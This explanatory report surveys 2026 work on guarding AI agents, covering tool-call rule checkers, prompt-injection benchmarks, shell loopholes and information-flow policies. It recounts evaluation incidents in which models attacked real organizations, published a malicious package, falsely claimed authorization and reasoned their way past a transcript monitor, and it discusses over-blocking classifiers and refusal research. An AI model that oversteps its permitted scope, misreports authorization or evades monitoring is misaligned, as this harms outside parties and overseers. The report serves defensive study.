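| Telecom | 75.1 → 75.3 | 55.1 → 2.4 |
| Customer service | 71.1 → 29.0 | 72.4 → 7.2 |
| Medical | 45.9 → 0.3 | 53.8 → 14.2 |
| Travel | 66.6 → 0.0 | 64.3 → 0.0 |
| Finance | 86.7 → 0.0 | 35.6 → 0.0 |

The telecom tasks rarely required the agent to change anything, so protection there did not hurt its performance. Being unable to book anything made the travel agent useless, but it also prevented attackers from tricking it into making a booking. The zeros for travel and finance are therefore weak evidence of how well the rules separate good calls from bad ones. Sankar and colleagues acknowledge that the read-only setting overstates the protection a more useful deployment would get. To be useful, the travel agent would need permission to book and the customer's approvals, and some attacks might then get through.

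A checker of tool calls can't stop an agent from doing harm with words, which even the read-only agents could do. In all 289 attacks that succeeded despite LeanGuard, the agent changed nothing through its tools. Instead, it misreported a bill, for example, or gave a patient a manipulated diagnosis.

### Why a shell defeats the rules

LeanGuard can check an exchange because the tool's name and the details of the call determine its effects. For DTap, the researchers wrote a contract for each of 199 tools that lists what a call does. They couldn't do this for a shell, a tool that runs any command the agent types. A command to run a project's tests may start a script that the agent wrote earlier, and that script may delete files or send data to a stranger. To list the effects in advance, the checker would have to predict what an arbitrary program will do, and no method can do that in general.

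The checker must therefore block the shell or allow it unchecked, and LeanGuard blocks it. Of the 5,792 calls LeanGuard stopped because it couldn't determine their effects, 2,728 were general shell commands, and success on ordinary file-system tasks fell from 22.2% to 3.0%. If engineers permit the shell instead, the agent can use it to do much of what the rules forbid elsewhere. Some narrower tools have the same problem. LeanGuard stopped 835 stock-market orders that named no price, because nobody can know their exact cost beforehand.

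*SkillGuard* (2026) describes a compromise in which a second language model reads the command and any scripts it refers to, and infers which permissions they need. If this analysis fails, SkillGuard blocks the command. But the model can also infer the wrong permissions, so the compromise lacks the certainty that made fixed rules attractive.

Another approach is to check what a program does while it runs. In *ActPlane*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) put the checks in the kernel, the core of the operating system, which programs rely on to open files, start other programs and connect to the network. A rule can stop the program git from recording a change to the code until the tests have passed, even if the command is buried in a script, where a check on tool calls alone would miss it. The agent could evade a rule about git by writing a substitute for it, although the substitute's network connections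 would still be visible to the kernel. *Permission Denied* (2026) uses simpler limits on network access, files and privileges, which every program the agent starts inherits.

In *FLOWSH*, Kim, Trampert and colleagues (2026) describe a shell that delays a command's changes to files. It runs each command in an isolated area and keeps the changes in a separate layer until the command finishes. It then applies them if the rules allow and otherwise asks the user. The shell checks each network request before sending it, because information can't be taken back once a server has received it. Even a request to read a web page is treated as a possible leak, since the address can contain data. Kim and colleagues point to a case in which OpenAI agents had read-only web access but still managed to post on a public wiki and exchange messages with other agents.

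Kim and colleagues compared their shell with a permissive sandbox that asks the user whenever it can't guarantee safety. Their shell needed 5.8 times fewer approvals per completed task on office work and 22.5 times fewer on a benchmark of command-line tasks, but its completion rate was 7.9 percentage points lower on the office work and 9.7 points lower on the command-line tasks. Users may also answer more carefully when they get fewer requests. Kim and colleagues cite Anthropic as reporting that users approve about 93% of its coding agent's permission requests and pay less attention as the requests pile up.

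### Tracking where information came from

To decide which effects are safe, FLOWSH labels data as trusted or untrusted and records who may read it. If a command reads an untrusted web page and a confidential file, its output inherits the restrictions of both. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, apply the same idea to messages and tool calls, including those that pass between several agents. One of their rules is

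Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).

It blocks an action that sends something outside the organization if untrusted material may have influenced the action and the action may carry secrets. This is useful for email, where the same tool call can be harmless or a leak depending on what went into the message. The guarantee depends on the same assumptions as LeanGuard's, that the recorded facts are true and every relevant action goes through the monitor.

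Nobody can tell which of the texts a language model has read influenced its next action. The monitor has to assume that all of them did, so one untrusted document can affect everything the agent does afterwards. Palumbo and colleagues measured how this affects performance on AgentDojo, another prompt-injection benchmark. An agent whose only defence was a repeated reminder of the user's request completed 83.7% of ordinary tasks, and 14.1% of attacks on it succeeded. With a policy that blocked consequential actions once the agent had read untrusted content, the figures were 33.2% and 0.6%. With a more selective policy, which checked whether the user had requested the particular action and where its target came from, they were 62.5% and 0.9%. This seems a much better trade-off, though the agent still completed far fewer tasks than the one with only the reminder.

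### Who writes the rules

For LeanGuard's customer-service policies, an AI tool drafted rules from the benchmark's text, and the researchers reviewed and corrected them by hand. The proofs don't catch mistakes made at this stage. *AgentGuard* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) lets users write rules by filling in forms, and the rules can send a call to a person for review.

Written policies also leave out details that a program needs. Zheng and colleagues studied the instruction files for coding agents in 64 popular software projects. Of the policies that a program could in principle check, 73.6% depended on information missing from the text, such as which command runs the tests. In ActPlane, the agent can fill in these details and write rules for itself, but its rules can only add to the restrictions that its operators loaded beforehand.

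*Sapien* (2026) describes a system that has a language model write a new policy for each task before the agent starts work. This policy can be narrower than a company-wide one, but it can contain only what the request makes clear. Progent, an earlier system, also generates policies from the user's task. Yu, Kim and Choi tested it on banking tasks in *NOMOS* (2026). One user asked the agent to pay a bill "like last month" without naming an account, so the policy couldn't specify the right account and didn't block payments to an attacker's account.

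Yu and colleagues' system compiles a company's written policy into fixed rules once. A language model proposes the rules, and an ordinary program repairs or rejects those that can't work. On the airline tasks of τ²-bench, the share of database-changing calls that broke the policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6%, and on the retail tasks it fell from 30.8% to 6.9%. Part of the airline result comes from the agent making only a third as many changes with the rules in place, but it also completed slightly more tasks.

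### When the rules are wrong

One of Yu and colleagues' first-draft rules would have stopped every conversation at the start. The shop's policy told the agent to authenticate customers before doing anything else. The language model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated, including the two tools that perform authentication. The program caught the mistake by comparing the rule with the list of tools.

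It couldn't catch a rule that was workable but the opposite of the policy. The phone company's policy required the agent to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment. The draft rule prohibited payment requests while a bill was overdue. Yu and colleagues found the error by replaying old conversations from an unguarded agent. In conversations that had ended successfully, the rule would have blocked 47 of 49 payment requests.

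Their program examines rules one at a time, so two rules can still block each other. The game-solving method behind shields can look for such dead ends. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to turn a company's manual into a shield for tool calls that also suggests next steps to the agent. On one set of banking tasks, a small model completed none of the tasks correctly in all five attempts without the shield's advice, but 76% of them with it. The method still relies on a language model to translate the manual into formal rules. To check the translation, a second agent writes test cases from the manual and labels each as compliant or not, and an ordinary program compares these labels with the results of applying the translated rules. Agreement is evidence that the translation is right but doesn't prove it.

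Rules that are too loose are harder to notice, because they don't stop the agent from finishing its task. In the banking tests, Yu and colleagues' rules allowed payments to anyone in the customer's transaction history. The rules blocked every attempted payment to the attacker's account, but an injected instruction could still cause a payment to someone the customer had paid before. In one such case, the agent sent $40,000 in four instalments when the user had only asked a question.

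*ToolGuardian* (2026) recommends testing rules against scenarios that other people have written. An error in Yu and colleagues' airline rules shows why this independence matters. The policy forbids changing the flights on a basic-economy ticket but allows an upgrade to a better cabin, and the compiled rule refused both. The researchers' handwritten reference rules contained the same mistake, so comparing the two sets couldn't reveal it. The researchers found the mistake by having another language model review the refused calls against the full policy, then checking the disagreements themselves.

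## The 2026 cybersecurity tests that ran without the intended barrier

In July 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, discovered that models in some of its cybersecurity tests had reached the internet and broken into real organizations' systems. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the company that built the tests, had known that the models had internet access.

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a machine on a simulated network and retrieve hidden data, the "flag". They measure what a model could do for an attacker, so Anthropic had switched off the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks. The models still had their safety training. Anthropic told them in the prompt that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected to the internet.

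### Four incidents

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic began checking its own tests two days later. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs that found three incidents across six runs. The review missed some transcripts, and Anthropic found a fourth incident among them in August. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds that a wider scan of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious. The low rate of incidents doesn't show that the models nearly always hold back, since a model that could solve its exercise had no reason to look further.

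The first incident, in January, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The model accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to end the exercise, but a fault in Anthropic's test software prevented it from doing so. It tried to give up seven more times. It also gained administrator access to an outside party's machine and read one person's personal information.

Claude Opus 4.7's task was to attack a fictional company whose name closely matched a real company's. In four runs it found the real company and attacked it instead. It extracted credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data, and in one run it deleted a user's account.

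Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository where programmers get most Python software. PyPI removed the package within an hour, but 15 outside systems had already installed it. Anthropic believes all of them belonged to security companies that scan new packages for malware. One of these companies leaked its credentials in the process, and Mythos 5 used them to enter its live database.

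The last model was an internal research model, roughly as capable as Mythos 5. Its target machine shut down automatically after 24 hours, so the model looked for the flag elsewhere and broke into one company's system. When Anthropic contacted the organizations from the first three incidents, the two it could reach had not noticed anything.

### A barrier and a statement that there is one

A sealed network works regardless of what the model believes, but a prompt saying that the network is sealed can affect only the model's reasoning, and in these tests it misled the model. If a model accepts that it has no internet access, it has to conclude that any website it reaches is part of the exercise, and it will take a convincing website only as a sign that the exercise is elaborate. Mythos 5, for example, mistook the security companies' scanners for scripted actors.

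An instruction not to use the internet doesn't block access either, but it still applies if the network turns out to be open, whereas the claim "You do not have internet access" becomes false. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) therefore seems right to ask testers to phrase boundaries as instructions rather than as claims about the environment. The prompts in the four incidents contained no such instruction and set no limits on where the models could look for the flag.

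In von Wright's terms, the testers had meant the barrier to prevent the models from attacking outsiders. Without it, they depended on the models to forbear, which they had not planned for.

### What was left to hold the models back

Anthropic concedes that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Nobody was monitoring the runs closely enough to intervene. The remaining safeguard was the models' safety training, which played little part in ending most of the attacks. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, Opus 4.7 stopped when the company's server no longer responded. Mythos 5 was preparing another malicious package when its session timed out. The early Opus 4.6 used up its token allowance.

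Only the internal research model stopped by itself. It recognized the name of a real company, declared the company out of scope and ended its attack. In July, Anthropic found this encouraging because the model was the newest of the three it had examined by then.

The researchers also replayed the run from the point where the model had recognized the company, letting it take up to ten more actions while another model simulated the outside world's responses. Anthropic reports that the tested model backed off in only 5.5% of these replays. If every stretch of ten actions carried an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the model would have about even odds of stopping within 120 actions. If the chances were strongly correlated, it might never have stopped, and Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth. The model backed off every time the researchers inserted a statement into its reasoning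 that the situation was real, and never when they inserted one that it was simulated.

Another change to the instructions worked much earlier in the run. The researchers told the model that it could end a broken task without penalty if it gave a valid reason. In every replay, it quit within four turns of discovering that its target was gone, before it had attacked any outsider. The early Opus 4.6 had also tried to quit but couldn't. A working way to quit might therefore have averted two of the four incidents, with almost no downside.

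### From operational failure to misalignment

Anthropic changed its explanation of the incidents over six weeks. In July it said they were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that the systems they attacked were simulated. At the end of August it still blamed operational security but also named two alignment problems, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. By 9 September Anthropic was calling the models' behaviour misaligned. It said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said it believed.

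Mythos 5 gave the strongest reasons for the change. Early in its run, it had reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then convinced itself that the internet was simulated. To test whether the evidence supported this, the researchers showed the output of each of its tool calls, one at a time, to fresh copies of Mythos 5. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system, whereas Mythos 5 had clearly labelled only about 1% that way during the run.

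The researchers also edited the transcript just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan. When they added evidence that the internet was real, the share of replays in which the model's reasoning acknowledged that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. The share in which it acted outside the test environment stayed at about 45%. This suggests that a sincere belief in the simulation was not driving the attacks, since weakening that belief should have reduced them.

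The belief did affect the model's behavior, though. When the researchers added a line stating that the host was live on the public internet, Mythos 5 never uploaded the package there, although in 22% of replays it searched for a simulated place to upload it. This fits biased reasoning better than indifference to harm. The model stopped when the evidence was unambiguous, and otherwise interpreted it in whatever way let the task continue. Tools that interpret a model's internal activity also detected some unspoken doubts about the simulation, but Anthropic treats this as weak evidence because the tools can produce false explanations.

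Opus 4.7's behavior needs a different explanation, because it recognized that its target was a real company. It assumed that the company had agreed to take part. When the researchers asked whether it was authorized to access the system, it answered yes in 75% of samples, but when they asked who had given permission, it always admitted that nobody had. In replays of the attack, more evidence that the company was real made no difference. A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted cut the share of replays in which the model accessed the system from about 69% to 23%, and most of the remaining access was read-only.

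Anthropic found no single root cause in training, but it identified one probable contributor. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, and the training for one included tasks with a legitimate obstacle, where the model earned a reward only for accepting failure. Employees found the version trained without these tasks more usable, and Anthropic released it. Anthropic now calls leaving the tasks out a mistake.

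The September account is better supported, at least for Mythos 5. The July account is still right that a sealed network would have prevented all four incidents, but this explains only how the models could reach real systems. Both accounts come from the company that made the models, and much of the evidence depends on other language models' classifications of the results.

One of Anthropic's monitors reads transcripts after the fact, including the model's reasoning. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the reasoning referred to a simulation and this led the monitor to classify the attack as harmless. Without the reasoning, it flagged about half. A check on each tool call, of the kind Anthropic uses in its coding product, would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions but only 7% of the internal research model's.

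### A test with intended internet access

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also had an incident between 25 and 28 July. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute had deliberately given its agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' cyber safeguards. It ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times across seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

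In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI noticed unusual network traffic on 28 July and stopped the runs within about an hour. It found no resulting harm, but acknowledged that in several cases the outcome depended on people being vigilant rather than on a technical barrier.

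AISI meant the agents to have internet access, so a false claim about that access can't explain this incident. Mythos 5 nevertheless described the people it was targeting as simulated. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often inferred this from a project file containing instructions for an AI coding assistant. Many human programmers use such assistants, so the file was no evidence either way. This counts against the July explanation, in which Anthropic's false statement was the main cause. The comparison is imperfect, though, because in some of AISI's runs an error in the prompt made the task look impossible by permitted means, which may have encouraged the model to look for others.

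Järviniemi and colleagues also replayed the attack with simulated tool responses. In long tasks, software periodically condenses the model's earlier work into a summary from which the model continues. They added to this summary up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked, that the attack would do harm and was out of scope. It still went ahead in every sample with all 16. Five other models, including newer ones from Anthropic and OpenAI, also frequently attacked in situations where they said this would harm real people. The size of the difference between the models' answers and their actions depended partly on how the researchers phrased the question.

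### Whether a clear scope would have been enough

No one had explicitly told the models in either organization's tests to leave outsiders alone. Anthropic wrote in July that Claude would probably not have gone onto the internet if the prompt had explained which systems were in scope. AISI says it was previously unclear whether models with alignment training needed such instructions.

Opus 4.7 offers the best support for this view because it left the real company alone in every replay where the user said access was prohibited. Mythos 5 was less dependable. Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope, and varied the number of turns between the reminder and the harmful action.

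| Turns since the reminder | Replays in which Mythos 5 stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

These reminders came when the model was already heading toward an attack, so a rule in the original prompt might work better. But that rule might be far back in the model's context by the time it matters, since Opus 4.7 took about 1,800 actions before it came across the real company. Järviniemi and colleagues tried a blunter warning by adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the edited summary, and Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

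Anthropic later tested more directly whether models obey stated limits, using simulated exercises that could be solved only by going outside the stated scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33% for the newer Claude Mythos 5.1. These rates are probably too high, because another model was actively trying to provoke bad behaviour. In every harmful run, the model also treated at least part of the situation as fake, this time correctly. A clear scope would probably have prevented the Opus 4.7 incident, because that model was mistaken about what it was permitted to do. With Mythos 5, a clear scope would have reduced the risk, but nobody should have relied on it in place of a sealed network.

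### Changes to the tests

Anthropic paused external cybersecurity tests of unreleased models until its partners had accepted new rules. It now asks them to run such tests without internet access by default and to verify this before every evaluation. Before testing, partners should also have the model itself try to escape the test environment, under close human supervision, and confirm that the exercise can be solved. Every prompt should state the scope, and a monitor given that scope should end any run that violates it. For its own tests, Anthropic built a classifier that checks tool calls before they run and blocks attempts to escape or to use unexpected internet access.

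AISI paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests too. It resumed most testing around the start of October, after tightening internet access, adding live monitoring and revising how it designs tests (AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). AISI (2026) has since stated that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected.

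METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, agreed to investigate Anthropic's four incidents, initially for eight weeks, with access to transcripts and staff. It does not appear to have published its findings by early December 2026. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which METR published in October, is separate from this investigation and relied only on the document it reviewed.

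Testers can also simulate everything the model touches, so that no action has an effect outside the test. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes doing this with GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, before its release. The model attacked outsiders more often than its predecessors. But a model that recognizes the simulation may attack because nobody will get hurt. When Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the July incident with GPT-6 Astra, it showed so much awareness of being in a simulation that they left its results out.

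## Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, one model with two sets of restrictions

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released one language model under two names, with identical weights but different safeguards. Anyone could use Claude Fable 5, but only a small group of organizations that protect important software could use Claude Mythos 5, which took most of the unsanctioned actions in AISI's July test. Other AI systems monitor Fable 5 for requests about a few dangerous subjects and send those to a weaker model. Anthropic lifted some of these safeguards for Mythos 5.

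By April, Anthropic had built a similar model, Claude Mythos Preview, but offered it only to selected cybersecurity defenders because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic said then that it hoped to give everyone a model of this class once safeguards could reliably prevent misuse. The June release let Anthropic sell the model's other abilities without its hacking skills.

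### How a request reaches the weaker model

Classifiers, smaller AI systems that sort text into categories, monitor Fable 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes two stages for cybersecurity. First, a probe screens every conversation by reading the model's internal activity. If the probe flags something, a separate language model reads the conversation, and the two results together determine whether to block it. Anthropic trained this second classifier on harmful exchanges and on attacks generated by its own automated attackers. The company gave extra weight to long tasks in which the model works as an agent, since these make large-scale abuse possible.

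In the Claude apps, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers the blocked request, and the user gets a notice. Developers who build on Fable 5 get a refusal with a stated reason by default, but they can turn on the fallback. The fallback is useful when someone's harmless question about a firewall is blocked, because a slightly worse answer is much better than none.

The fallback to Opus 4.8 makes help with these high-risk requests much less effective, but doesn't eliminate it. In one of Anthropic's tests, models had to turn known crashes in the Firefox browser into working exploits. With safeguards off, Opus 4.8 succeeded in 8.8% of trials and Mythos 5 in 88.4%. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) went too far in reporting that Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete such requests.

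The classifiers cover four subjects: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, distillation, and frontier AI development. In distillation, a competitor collects a model's answers in bulk to train its own model. Frontier AI development includes designing AI chips and building the systems that train large models. Anthropic's first safeguard for frontier AI development altered the model's capabilities while it was running, but within days the company replaced it with the same fallback to an Opus model. The fallback is easier to check because it comes with a notice, whereas a deliberately weakened answer can look like the model's best effort.

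At launch, Anthropic reported that these safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. In the other sessions, users were in effect working with Mythos 5.

### Scores with and without the safeguards

Anthropic published scores for both versions on a few benchmarks. Because the versions have the same weights, any difference beyond chance comes from the safeguards. The table shows percentage scores on three benchmarks of programming and command-line work and one of operating a computer (OSWorld-Verified), with Opus 4.8 for comparison.

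| Benchmark | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 95.5 | 95 | 88.6 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 80.3 | 80 | 69.2 |
| OSWorld-Verified | 85.0 | 85.0 | 83.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 88.0 | 84.3 | 82.7 |

Only Terminal-Bench, which consists of command-line tasks, shows much of a gap (3.7 points). In 20.9% of Fable 5's trials, the classifiers triggered and Opus 4.8 finished the task. If the safeguards didn't affect the other trials, the interrupted ones must have scored about 18 points lower than they would have with Mythos 5 (3.7 ÷ 0.209). That is surprisingly large, since Opus 4.8 scores only about 5 points below Mythos 5 on the whole benchmark. The classifiers may have triggered on the tasks where the two models differ most, or it may be hard to take over a task halfway through. Chance could also explain much of a gap as small as 3.7 points.

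For cybersecurity, Anthropic published no separate scores for Fable 5, on the grounds that they would be nearly identical to those of Opus 4.8. On ExploitBench, where models try to exploit flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, the classifiers flagged 407 of Fable 5's 410 attempts. Without safeguards, Mythos 5 reached 10.75 of the 16 milestones on average and Opus 4.8 reached 5.56. The public version therefore loses about half of the measured ability, although nobody changed a single weight. (The flags came after 27 turns on average, so the stronger model had already done some of the work.)

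Fable 5 and Mythos 5 directly show that permitted behaviour can change while capability stays the same. A tester with access only to Fable 5 who tried to measure its hacking skills would mostly be measuring Opus 4.8, and would badly underestimate what the model itself can do.

Anthropic kept this arrangement when it updated both versions on 9 November. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the new versions are one model, and organizations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for the less restricted version. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3% on one benchmark of scientific work. For cybersecurity and protein design, it gives scores only for Mythos 5.2.

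Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* explains that, in most Claude apps, Fable 5.2 passes flagged cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology requests to Opus 5, even though the newer Opus 5.5 is available. Opus 5.5 is probably too capable to be the fallback, which has to be weak in the subject of the flagged request. With its safeguards off, Opus 5.5 scored higher than Mythos 5.1, the previous restricted model, on two cybersecurity benchmarks and one protein design benchmark.

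### What refusal training teaches

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 also share a restriction inside the model, which Anthropic trained to decline dangerous requests. In the simplest form of refusal training, a developer fine-tunes a model on harmful requests paired with refusals, mixed with ordinary requests paired with helpful answers. The model learns what counts as harmful from these examples rather than from a definition, so it can learn the wrong pattern.

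*Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) traced one common mistake, refusing harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, to the wording of the refusals in training data. Most of these refusals begin with a stock apology and then give reasons. After fine-tuning on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 such refusals, the model Llama-3.1-8B answered only 2% of the harmful requests on two benchmarks, but it also answered only about 40% of the harmless requests that resembled harmful ones. When a user asked how to blow up a balloon, it apologized and warned about safety.

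When the researchers cut the apologies and trained the model on the reasons alone, it answered 71% of the harmless requests on one benchmark and 60% on another. It still answered 2% of the harmful requests on one benchmark, but on the other the share rose from 2% to 6%. When the reasons named the requested action, the model answered even more of the harmless requests, 80% and 72%, and answered 4% and 5% of the harmful ones.

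A plausible explanation is that the same apology fits every harmful request, so the model learns to produce it whenever a request contains words like "blow up". A sentence about the penalties for counterfeiting fits only a request about counterfeiting, so the model has to take the request's meaning into account. Kim and Kim worked with small models, so their figures are weak evidence of how often a commercial assistant refuses needlessly. Still, the results show that some needless refusals come from careless training data and could be removed with little loss of safety.

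### How a model represents refusal

At each step, a language model's internal activity is a long list of numbers, which researchers can treat as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Earlier work had found that a single direction in this space largely determines whether a model refuses. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) asked whether this also holds for refusals unrelated to danger, such as when a model declines a request that is too vague to answer or that requires a body.

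Researchers sorted refusals into 11 categories. For each category, they took the difference between the model's average activity on requests it should decline and on harmless ones. The resulting directions were clearly distinct, with a typical similarity of 0.4 to 0.6 on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. The directions for safety refusals were more similar to one another than to the rest.

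But when the researchers pushed the model's activity along each of these directions, the model refused more harmful requests and more harmless ones, and the proportions were about the same for every direction. The direction mainly affected the style of the refusal, such as whether the model cited a policy or asked for missing details. Joad and colleagues also broke the activity down into smaller features and found a core that many kinds of refusal share, along with features specific to certain subjects and styles.

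Making a model refuse more or less often therefore only exchanges one kind of mistake for the other. To reduce both, developers have to make the model better at telling requests apart, as Kim and Kim did by changing the training data. The inner layer also depends on who holds the model, because people can undo refusal training in an open-weight model.

### From conversation to tool use

Much refusal training consists of conversations, but an agent can do harm through a tool call without writing a harmful sentence. Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, tested whether refusals carry over to tool use. They gave eight open-weight models the same harmful requests in several settings, including one where the model answered in words and another where it had the tools to carry out the request and an instruction to use them.

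All eight models refused less often with tools, by between 15.5 and 84.4 percentage points. Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate fell from 94.1% to 9.6%, and Qwen3-32B's from 96.8% to 29.5%. Gemma-4-12B, the most robust model, fell from 93.5% to 78.0%. The researchers used a judge model to assess the conversations and a program to detect the harmful tool calls, so the sizes of these gaps are approximate, but the measuring method is unlikely to explain a drop as large as Llama-3.1-8B's.

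Intermediate settings helped locate the cause. Telling models that they were agents, without giving them tools, made little consistent difference. Showing them the relevant tools reduced refusals in every model, even when they were still asked to answer in words. In Llama-3.1-8B, the refusal rate fell to 39.5%.

Rodríguez and colleagues could detect from the models' internal activity that a request was harmful about as well with tools as without. With tools, however, the signal had to be much stronger before the model refused, and the remaining refusals were easier to overcome with attacks. A developer who tests refusals only in conversation may therefore greatly overestimate how safe the same model will be as an agent. None of the eight models was a Claude model, but the result supports Anthropic's decision to train Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers mainly on long agentic tasks, where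 a model's own refusals may be least reliable.

### The price of a safety margin

Fable 5's classifiers also make mistakes, many of them by design. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of probably harmless requests that the classifiers block anyway. A wide margin catches more of the harmful requests that look innocent. It also limits the damage from jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model or its safeguards into allowing something they should block. A jailbreak that gets only slightly past the boundary reaches only requests that were probably harmless. Anthropic made the margin wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

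The classifiers trigger in just under 5% of sessions, and nearly everyone affected is likely to be innocent. Suppose that one session in a thousand is malicious and the classifiers catch every one. If they trigger in 50 sessions out of a thousand, 49 of the people affected have done nothing wrong. Some users are also affected much more than others. At launch, Fable 5 passed most requests about biology and chemistry to Opus 4.8, so a biochemist might have seen a fallback on most requests, while a novelist might never have seen one.

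This was hard to avoid because useful and harmful biology overlap. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, whose developers isolated toxic parts of snake venom that make blood pressure crash.

In August, Anthropic rewrote the rules that define what the biology classifier should block and retrained it. In the company's tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%, and the classifier still generally caught harmful requests and research that could be used for good or harm. Most of the original fallbacks were therefore probably unnecessary. Anthropic argues that developing a more precise classifier first would have delayed the whole release by weeks or months. Releasing sooner seems reasonable for most users, who had no questions about biology, but it didn't help biologists. Even after the update, requests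 about virology, toxicology and molecular design still triggered fallbacks, and Anthropic conceded that Fable 5 wasn't yet usable for professional biology research.

Researchers at Amazon found a way to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that demonstrated an exploit. After the US government learned of this, it imposed export controls on both models on 12 June. The controls required Anthropic to block foreign nationals from using them. Because the company couldn't reliably check nationality in real time, it suspended both models for everyone. Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

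Anthropic says that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that even its small Claude Haiku 4.5 could write the same demonstration. If so, the bypass gave attackers nothing new. Anthropic still trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and acknowledged that the classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. AI developers probably have an incentive to block too much, because a bypass is public and embarrassing even when it does no damage, while the programmers who get a worse answer are hard to count.

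It is harder to say how much protection users get in return. At launch, Anthropic reported that outside testers had spent over 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour, and had found none. But AISI had made progress towards one in a brief testing period. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent such jailbreaks completely, and aims to make them slow and expensive enough that it can detect them before anyone uses them at scale. To do this, it required all traffic on these models to be stored for 30 days, which is another drawback for customers with confidential data.

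### The case for tiered access

Under tiered access, different groups of users get the same model with different restrictions. The best argument for it is that defenders keep the capability. A security team needs to find the same flaws as an attacker, preferably before the attacker does, and a model without that skill would help neither. Anthropic can also lift different safeguards for different groups. At launch, it planned to give the software defenders a version without the cybersecurity safeguards, and selected biologists a version without the biology safeguards but with the cybersecurity ones.

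One of Anthropic's exercises shows both what biologists gain from Mythos 5 and why the company restricts access to it. Six biologists with doctorates, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to design a way to protect crops from a hypothetical engineered fungus. Two of the three teams without a plant disease specialist did better than all three teams with one. Six teams are too few to prove much, but if Mythos 5 can substitute for scarce expertise in protecting crops, it can probably do some of the same for someone attacking them, and removing the knowledge from the model would end both uses.

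The other advantage is that Anthropic can change the restrictions later. It widened the cybersecurity restrictions in June and narrowed the biology ones in August by retraining classifiers, which are much smaller than the model they monitor. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic relaxed the cybersecurity restrictions to let ordinary users look for vulnerabilities in source code. Filtering hazardous texts out of the pretraining data doesn't allow this flexibility.

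The arrangement also gives whoever does the vetting a great deal of power. At first Anthropic admitted only a small number of organizations, and it planned the wider release of Mythos 5 in consultation with the US government. A well-known security company has a good chance of getting access, but an independent researcher, or a laboratory in a country that the US government distrusts, may not get it even with a good reason to ask. The verification programs that Anthropic had opened by November are an improvement because anyone with relevant work can apply, but the company still decides. Vetting also covers only the user's intentions, so it offers no protection if the model itself goes too far, as Mythos 5 did in the tests that ran without safeguards.

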